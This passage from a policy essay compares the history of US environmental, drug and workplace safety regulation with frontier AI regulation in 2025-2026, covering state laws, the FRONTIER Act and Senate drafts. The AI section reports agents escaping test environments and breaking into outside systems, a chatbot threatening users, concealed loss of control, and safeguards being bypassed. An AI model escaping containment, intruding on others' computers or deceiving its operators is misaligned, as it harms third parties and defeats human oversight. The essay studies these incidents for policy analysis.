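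A more serious problem is that the study credits the act with some improvements that would have happened anyway, because its imagined history without the act leaves them out. Cities and states, including St. Louis and California, were already tightening their own rules before 1970, and they would surely have done more without a federal law. The $22 trillion is also a total, so the benefits of a few very good rules, such as the removal of lead from gasoline, could hide others that were not worth their cost.

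These objections weaken the 40-to-1 figure much more than the conclusion that the act was worthwhile. Even if the true benefits were an eighth of the EPA's estimate, they would be about five times the costs. The economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone also found benefits without using the EPA's model. They compared counties that had to clean up their air under the 1970 act with counties that did not, and estimated in 2003 that the act prevented about 1,300 infant deaths in 1972.

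These gains came with job losses in some places. Greenstone estimated in 2002 that counties under the stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. The national loss was smaller because some of those jobs moved elsewhere.

The EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* puts the benefits of the Act's 1990 amendments at more than 30 times their cost. About 85% of those benefits come from fewer early deaths, so the estimate depends heavily on how the EPA counts and values them.

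### Did the 1962 drug law cost lives?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments, which made companies prove that a new drug worked, had done more harm than good. Companies had introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed nearly all of the drop to the law. He also found little evidence that doctors had been wasting much money on ineffective new drugs. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

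Grabowski and Vernon agreed in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation had been a major cause of higher research costs and risks. They added that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could better afford the tests. But thalidomide had also made companies and doctors more cautious, and researchers may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. In a later study with Lacy Thomas, Grabowski and Vernon found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain, which had looser rules. This suggests that regulation caused a good part of the American decline, but not nearly all of it.

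Peltzman probably also underestimated how many useless drugs were on sale. By 1984, the FDA's review of drugs approved before 1962 had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Another reply, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, argues that without an official referee, companies that run cheap, poor trials would drive out those that pay for good ones. If so, some of the drugs Peltzman counted as lost would have been of little use, and doctors would have struggled to tell which.

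Regulators also have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one. Everyone could see the children thalidomide injured, but a patient who dies waiting for a medicine usually doesn't know it exists.

### Why OSHA takes years to write a rule

After Congress creates a regulator, the regulator still has to write most of its rules. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the 58 major standards OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010 took an average of 93 months, or almost eight years. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years. OSHA issued 47 of the 58 before 2000.

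| Step | What slows it down |
|---|---|
| Showing that employers can comply | OSHA must study each affected industry separately, and usually needs the employer's permission to visit |
| Surveying an industry | Designing the survey and getting White House approval takes at least a year |
| Consulting small businesses | A formal panel adds about eight months |
| White House review | The president's budget office checks the rule and its estimated costs and benefits |
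| Public hearing | Companies and unions may be allowed to cross-examine witnesses |
| Lawsuits | Courts demand more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies |

Changes of leadership cause further delay, because OSHA's chiefs typically serve about three years and bring new priorities. In the late 1990s the agency put nearly 50 staff, instead of the usual five, on a rule about repetitive strain and other injuries to muscles and joints, and other rules had to wait. OSHA finished that rule within a year of proposing it, but Congress struck it down in 2001.

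Delays in regulation can allow preventable deaths to continue. In 1974, government scientists recommended a stricter limit on silica, the dust that killed the Hawk's Nest workers, but OSHA did not adopt one until 2016. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee in 2012 that OSHA expected the proposed limit to prevent 60 deaths a year. By then, the proposal had spent more than a year in White House review.

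Regulators can set standards faster than OSHA usually does. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA takes 50% longer than the EPA to set a standard. The Clean Air Act names 187 hazardous pollutants that the EPA must control, so the EPA does not have to prove that each one is dangerous before it sets a limit. OSHA's standards took an average of 55 months when Congress or a court gave it a deadline.

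### The benzene decision

OSHA's first limit for benzene, 10 parts per million (ppm) in air, came from a voluntary standard. In 1977 a federal study of two Ohio plants found at least five times the expected rate of leukemia among workers exposed in the 1940s. OSHA tried to impose an emergency limit of 1 ppm, but a court blocked it. In 1978 OSHA made 1 ppm the permanent limit without estimating how many cancers this would prevent. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

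The oil industry sued and won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the main opinion, although no majority agreed on all of his reasoning. Before OSHA could lower the existing limit, it had to show that workers faced a significant risk at that level. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was plainly not significant, while one in a thousand might well be.

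The Court had some reason for doubt. The Ohio study had wrongly reported that exposures at the two plants were mostly below 15 ppm. By OSHA's own figures, the rule would have required $266 million in new equipment and improved the air for only 35,000 workers.

OSHA issued the same 1 ppm limit in 1987, and this time no major party objected to the reduction. *With Regard for Persons* (Boyd 2023), a critique of the decision, cites an estimate that the delay would cause 275 deaths from two blood cancers. Another estimate ranged from 30 to more than 1,000 deaths from leukemia alone, which shows how uncertain the science still was. The Court caused only part of the delay, since OSHA did not publicly restart work on the rule until 1983.

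The decision also made it harder to regulate many chemicals at once. In 1989 OSHA tried to set or update limits for more than 400 air contaminants in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Many of OSHA's limits therefore still date from 1971.

The benzene case left open whether OSHA also had to show that a rule's benefits justified its costs. In 1981, the Supreme Court ruled in the cotton dust case that it did not, as long as industry could afford to comply. But President Reagan had just ordered agencies to calculate costs and benefits for White House review, and later presidents kept the requirement. OSHA therefore has to prepare a cost-benefit analysis, but the law does not let it use that analysis to choose a weaker limit on a toxic substance.

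### Did industry capture the regulators?

Regulatory capture means an industry steers its regulator to benefit itself. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. Balleisen and Brake, in *Historical perspective and better regulatory governance*, note that the idea helped justify deregulating transportation, energy and banking. In the airline industry, for example, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes, and it let in no new major airlines between 1938 and 1978.

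Some of the best evidence on OSHA and the EPA comes from the early 1980s. Reagan chose Thorne Auchter, a construction executive, to run OSHA. Auchter withdrew dozens of rules, cut inspections and said he wanted the agency to be a partner of business. OSHA even asked the Supreme Court to send back its cotton dust standard so the agency could rewrite it. At the EPA, Anne Gorsuch tried to cut staff and spending by 30%.

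But neither agency stayed under industry's control. The Court refused OSHA's request and upheld the cotton dust standard. Gorsuch had to resign in 1983, and William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, returned to restore public trust. Companies also fought OSHA hard, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had controlled it. By 1982, 138 of them belonged to a council that chemical and other trade groups founded to oppose OSHA's cancer policy. OSHA is also harder to capture than the airline board was, because it regulates nearly every industry.

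Industry had a more lasting influence on how agencies must prove harm. The same council lobbied for detailed numerical estimates of the risk from each chemical, which became standard after the benzene ruling. Boyd argues that companies wanted these estimates because they would slow regulation. That seems right about the motive, but the estimates also help agencies decide which dangers to tackle first.

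### The EPA and OSHA in 2025 and 2026

An agency's strength also depends on the president, who appoints its head and proposes its budget. The EPA had 16,155 employees when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That July, it said it was down to 12,448. The White House then asked Congress to cut the agency's budget for 2026 from $9.1 billion to $4.2 billion. Congress instead provided about $8.8 billion, but that did not bring back the staff who had left.

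The EPA closed its main research office in 2025. Graham (2026) reports in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* that the unit replacing this formerly independent office sits inside the administrator's office. Mulkey (2026) found in *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* that the agency still publishes air pollution data but left the cancer risk estimates out of its latest release. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on greenhouse gases from cars.

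The administration says it is removing unnecessary costs. Critics fear lasting damage to public health (Aldhous, 2026, *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*). Some EPA employees also object. Their union claims that the agency ended its contract partly to make it easier to discipline staff who had signed a letter criticizing the administrator, Lee Zeldin (Wagner, 2026, *EPA union sues management over contract termination*).

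OSHA has faced smaller proposed cuts. The White House asked Congress to reduce OSHA's 2026 budget from $632 million to $582 million and eliminate 223 positions. In July 2025 OSHA also proposed more than 20 changes to its rules, mostly to loosen them. One would limit its use of the general duty clause in inherently dangerous work, such as stunt performing and professional sports.

The slow procedures that delay new rules also protect existing ones, because an agency usually has to go through most of the same steps to repeal a standard. Inspections and research are much less protected. An administration can cut them within months, and a later one may need years to hire and train replacement staff.

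## How far has AI safety regulation got by December 2026?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires AI companies to meet safety standards for their most capable models. Three states have passed laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress has several bills and drafts. The Trump administration has used powers that Congress created for other purposes to temporarily restrict some models. The table compares this record with workplace safety regulation.

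| Stage | Workplace safety | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | 1870, Massachusetts labor bureau report | 2026, computer attacks by AI agents |
| Voluntary rules | 1908, U.S. Steel's safety committee | 2023, developers' own safety policies; 2026, voluntary federal reviews |
| State law | 1877, Massachusetts | 2025, California, followed by New York and Illinois |
| Federal bill with enforcement | 1968, Johnson's bill | 2026, FRONTIER Act |
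| Enforceable federal law | 1970, OSH Act | None |

Massachusetts passed its factory law after officials had described the harm, whereas California passed its first frontier AI law before the attacks that Congress is now debating. The regulatory lag is less than a year so far if counted from those attacks. But the state laws and federal bills mainly address catastrophes that have not happened, so a federal law passed soon could also count as having a negative lag, as nuclear reactor regulation did.

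### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by writing and running code. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, was probably describing this incident when she said on July 23 that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, "reaching systems it was never supposed to touch." Representative Lori Trahan's office published Houchin's remarks with the announcement of a bill that the two were sponsoring.

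LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two more incidents involving OpenAI. One, in May, concerned RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. The other, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal.

On September 16, ten House members who work on AI, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to House leaders. They called the recent incidents "warning shots," according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The same day, 20 advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts." The groups accused AI companies of not being fully open about times they had lost control of unreleased models.

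The attacks showed that agents can get out of a test environment and break into other people's computers. Neither the House members' announcement nor the advocacy groups' letter reports any deaths or injuries. Most of the bills and state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nobody has shown that an AI system has caused harm on that scale. The whistleblowers give good evidence that some insiders are worried, but weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

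The Hugging Face attack fits most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim, and suggested that worse might follow. The RubyGems incident fits less well, because OpenAI did not report it and it became known only later. Unlike the explosion at Farmington, an incident of this kind could be hidden, because a developer may hold the only records of what its unreleased models have done.

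Congress also had a proposal ready, as it had before Farmington. The main House bill came out in the same week as Houchin's remarks. A month later, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee amend and vote on the bill in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But LegiScan's record of the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), lists nothing after its referral to two committees on July 23. That is a slow start for a supposedly urgent bill, though the coal mine act also took 13 months to become law after Farmington.

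### What the states require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first of the state laws. It makes large frontier developers publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the plan must cover independent assessments, the company's internal governance, its response to incidents, and the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

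Under SB 53, a company writes its own safety plan, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking its promises. The law does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. It resembles the drug law of 1906, which punished false labels but let companies sell untested medicines. SB 53 does more to produce evidence, however, because the 1906 law did not make drug companies report harm to the government.

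New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law, but the state amended it in early 2026 to bring the two closer. Like California's law, it requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

Rules in Illinois and a second California law go beyond disclosure. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors to check their safety claims. Under California's SB 813, the state will designate and oversee organizations that verify AI risks. Government approval of these organizations might prevent a problem with the 1838 steamboat act, which let owners shop around for a lenient inspector.

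States mostly agree on which dangers to address, but they define key terms differently and cover different companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that seemingly minor details like these have often been serious obstacles to legislation. The differences also give developers a reason to want one national law, as conflicting state exhaust limits once did for carmakers.

### Executive orders and export controls

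In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too restrictive, and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

The administration became more concerned about AI's dangers in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. On June 2 Trump signed a second order, meant to improve computer security and give the government access to major new models before their release. This surprised some observers after the December order, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*.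 But these pre-release reviews were voluntary, and the order ruled out any mandatory license for releasing a model.

Later that month the administration nevertheless forced Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos and Fable. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told the company it needed export licenses for the models after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart.

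Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration had issued a rule covering weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

Officials have often stretched an old law to deal with a new danger, as the EPA did in its first months and Willard Wirtz did for the uranium miners. But Wirtz announced a numerical limit that mining companies could criticize at hearings. In August 2026 ARI complained that the administration was regularly preventing frontier model releases "based on unspecified criteria." ARI campaigns for stronger AI laws, and "regularly" may be an exaggeration, but developers had no published standard to work toward.

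The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than ordinary regulation. Commerce acted fast, restricting Anthropic's models in the same month as the president's order, but an administration can lift such restrictions just as quickly.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. In a joint Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, they praised the states' work but argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines." Supporters of federal air pollution laws had made the same argument about smoke.

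Under the draft, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks, pass outside audits and report incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also protect whistleblowers (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). It would make the government's AI testing center permanent in law and give it its own funding. The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (American Action Forum, *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*).

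Most of the argument was about preemption. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but let them regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would have displaced a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data. The sponsors said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general helping to enforce the new federal rules.

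Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" because it would make federal rules a maximum instead of a minimum. Bullock called the draft the best federal proposal yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws. Congress could also exempt particular states from preemption, as it did for California in the 1967 air pollution act.

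### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues turned the draft's rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, says the bill came seven weeks after the draft and calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

The duties depend on a company's size, and larger companies must also meet the requirements for smaller ones. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

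| Type of developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and obey a safety framework; pass a yearly outside audit |
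| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Pay a licensed outside organization to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed organization would have the harder job of deciding whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. It could see unredacted documents at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

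The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and it could be renewed only after a new finding of danger. Defying an order could cost the company $10 million a day. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the company could go to court.

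The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model's release, which is more power than OSHA has, since OSHA needs a judge to close a dangerous plant. But the bill leaves the burden of proof mostly with the government. Companies could release a model without the prior approval they need to sell a new drug. ARI credits the bill for giving the government this power, but objects that developers would decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, despite their strong incentive to release it.

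The ordinary fine of up to $1 million a day is probably large enough to matter. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, roughly a ninth of what the smallest "very large" developer spends on AI in a year. But the government would have to notice the violation, and the bill includes little about who would do that. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong article, notes that the July text creates the office in charge with a single line in the list of definitions. The official in charge, an under secretary chosen by the Secretary of Commerce, would license the outside organizations and receive the incident reports. The first steamboat law failed partly because Congress gave no office the job of running it.

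The under secretary would also have to write three sets of rules, each within 180 days. The fastest OSHA standard the GAO studied took more than twice that long. The FRONTIER Act's first rules should be easier to write, because they would cover company plans and licenses for verifiers rather than workers' exposure to hazards in dozens of industries, but a new office with few staff could easily miss the deadlines.

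The bill would also make the secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still use export controls by citing national security more generally, but it would find it harder to defend what Commerce did to Anthropic in June.

The bill's preemption of state law became narrower but permanent. States could not add their own requirements for outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk, and the summary lists the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that won the bill the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the draft. ARI remains unhappy that the ban on state rules has no end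 date.

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service carried her announcement, which said the full text would follow.

### The Senate's plans

Senate negotiators have discussed making it easier for the government to stop a model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

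| Proposal | Who checks the model or the company | What the government could do | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Outside auditors | Fine a company up to $1 million a day | No state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Auditors and licensed outside organizations | Also suspend a model in an emergency | No added state rules on catastrophic risk, permanently |
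| Senate draft, September | Still in dispute | Block the release of an unsafe model | Overrides state AI laws |

The duty of care resembles OSHA's general duty clause. It is flexible, but it could be as hard to interpret as the vague wording of the 1838 steamboat act.

As of mid-September the negotiators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz later said he would like to see "independent judges" of AI safety.

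Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own six-point framework on October 7. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, would write standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Government experts and outside groups would then test the models continuously. An aide suggested that national security experts might check whether a model could help design a biological weapon, while an outside group might check whether agents deceive their operators.

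Cantwell's framework would apply stricter oversight to systems that can improve themselves in ways that may get around safety controls. Developers would have to report incidents, including any such self-improvement that happens without human instruction. She has not yet decided how the government would enforce these rules. Her position has changed considerably since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards.

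Another House Democrat proposed relying more on liability, in a draft released on the same day as Cantwell's framework. The draft would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Lobbying by companies and safety groups

Most leading developers now say they want a federal law. ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for one. Khan writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that OpenAI's appeared on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

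That summer Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI, an industry body that would write and enforce rules for its members. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

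Developers have at least two reasons to support a federal law. They may believe their own warnings about the technology, and one national rule would spare them a growing number of state ones. Support for a federal law that lets states go further would suggest that a company wants more than relief from state rules. The 20 groups asked the Senate for such a law in September, and they also wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding standards.

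Both sides have spent heavily on election campaigns, and this spending can influence a legislator more than a meeting with a lobbyist can. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and later signed the September letter to the Senate. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. ARI has also run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to restrict state laws.

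Business is therefore more divided than it was over job safety in 1968, when the Chamber of Commerce led a fairly united opposition. Splits within an industry have helped safety laws pass before. But the companies that support a federal law do not all want the same one, and some may prefer a mild law to the state laws it would replace.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators. LawAI says OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason. Britain has no comparable law for frontier models, but its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers.

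### The new Congress

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on November 3, while the presidency remains Republican, as Frontier's *After the 2026 Election, AI Enters the Age of Operating Accountability* (2026) reports. Bills that the current Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, which may be why Trahan was still revising it in late November.

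Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which makes her framework more important than it was in October. Republican support will still matter, because most Senate bills need 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The White House and some Republicans in Congress have preferred voluntary standards and self-regulation.

The safety laws of 1970 passed under a divided government, but Nixon was competing with Democrats for votes on the environment and workplace safety. Trump cannot run again, so he has less to gain from competing for votes on AI safety, though another Republican might want to before the 2028 presidential election.

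## Should AI rules wait for documented harm?

By late 2026 Congress knew that AI agents could break into other companies' computers, but nobody had recorded a catastrophe of the kind most of the bills aim to prevent. Legislators may act too late if they wait for one, but acting sooner risks guarding against the wrong danger. The case for waiting is much stronger for rules that limit what developers can build or sell than for rules that make them report what they already know.

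### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change while few people use it, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, treats the dilemma as a conflict between knowledge and control.

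Leaded gasoline shows how evidence of harm can arrive after a product is in wide use. In 1923, when hardly any cars used it, scientists could not measure the harm from small doses of lead. By the 1970s they could measure much more of that harm, but millions of cars ran on leaded fuel.

Lawyers have a related term, the "pacing problem," for the law's inability to keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) says this makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. An international panel of 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called the AI version an "evidence dilemma." Early precautions may turn out to be useless, but if AI's abilities improve suddenly, waiting could make precautions impossible.

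Collingridge thought societies could manage the dilemma by keeping technologies easy to correct, and *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) says many others have recommended the same. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests either flexible rules or research into how people might react to a technology that does not exist yet. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work.

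### The case for waiting

Legislators may mistake a new danger for an old one. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?*, Howell argues that the rule requiring a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a car came from experience with runaway horses. Cars were easier to control than frightened horses, so the rule delayed faster travel without addressing the real risks of cars. It also kept pedestrians from learning to cope with traffic.

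The Red Flag Act is a poor example of this, because Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines two decades before Benz patented his car. The steamboat act of 1838 is a better example, because some of its technical rules may have made boats more dangerous. But Congress passed it after fourteen years of boiler explosions, so waiting for documented harm did not ensure that Congress got the details right.

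Existing law may also be enough. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) points out that fraud is illegal with or without AI, and that civil rights laws apply to hiring software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada negligent over a refund policy its chatbot had invented, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm thinks thousands of judges will learn more by deciding real disputes than legislators will by imagining future ones.

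The Air Canada case was easy because the passenger knew which company had misled him and how much it had cost him. Courts do much worse when victims cannot trace the harm, or when the damage is more than the company could pay. Chisholm accepts that such cases may need a rule before anyone is hurt, but he wants legislators to name the danger, show why current law falls short and write a remedy that fits. An AI-designed epidemic would probably pass that test, because no award of damages could undo it.

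Chisholm also borrows Mancur Olson's argument about small groups defeating large ones. Agencies and campaigners organize to prevent visible harm, he writes, while the many people who would benefit from faster innovation have no lobby. This fairly describes patients waiting for a delayed medicine. It fits AI less well, because the companies that profit from faster innovation have one of the best-funded lobbies in the country, and the people AI might harm are as scattered as those it might help.

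Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants governments to regulate a technology's effects rather than respond to people's fears about it. In Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, he recalls that an Ohio school board called the steam railroad "a device of Satan." He says regulators dealt with prices and worker safety and did not regulate the tracks and switches.

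Wheeler's advice is good for a technology with many uses, but it simplifies the history. Steamboat inspectors tested boilers, the Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors, and in 1893 Congress required railroads to install air brakes and automatic couplers. In each case it was simpler to make the machine safe than to supervise everyone who used it. Wheeler also wrote when he could still treat thinking machines as a distant prospect. His two lessons from history were "Don't panic and don't stand still," so he was not recommending inaction.

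### The case for acting early

In September 2024, Governor Newsom cited a lack of evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill on frontier AI. He said rules for AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science." That year 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

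Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can make evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can train a model to stop insulting a group of people, but subtler prejudice in its word choice is harder to detect and tends to remain.

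A good safety record may be weak evidence of safety if the danger is rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

Casper and colleagues also worry about who pays for the research. Most computer science professors have worked for a large technology company or taken its money, and five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business ties that it did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the comparison with lead has limits, because Robert Kehoe's laboratory had the study of lead almost to itself for decades, whereas universities, nonprofits and government institutes all test AI models. They still depend on the developers for access to unreleased models.

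One paper quotes pleas for more evidence without attribution and asks readers to guess which concerned tobacco, climate change or AI. The pleas sound much alike, which shows how useful the argument is to an industry with something to hide. But honest people use it too, and most of the public health delegates at the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline wanted clearer proof before banning it. A call for evidence is more suspicious when the person making it also opposes collecting it.

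Sudden harms are a separate reason to act early. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Losses from the flaw could spread through the market faster than a regulator could investigate, so the regulator may have to step in before much damage is visible.

### What California's experts took from history

After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two others to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), relies heavily on three historical cases.

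The first is the internet, whose designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were publishing figures on computer crime and arguing that most operating systems were too disorganized to secure. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses he exploited stayed in place as businesses and the public moved online.

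The second case is tobacco. Good evidence linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, and the companies' own research confirmed it while they publicly stressed the uncertainty. In 1966 the government required one line on each pack, warning that smoking "may be hazardous." The companies had fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that called for a skull and crossbones. Their 1998 settlement with the states cost them at least $200 billion over 25 years.

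In the third case, oil companies forecast global warming from the late 1960s. ExxonMobil's projections proved 63% to 83% accurate, yet the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outside experts should check what companies say about their own risks. They say they do not assume AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

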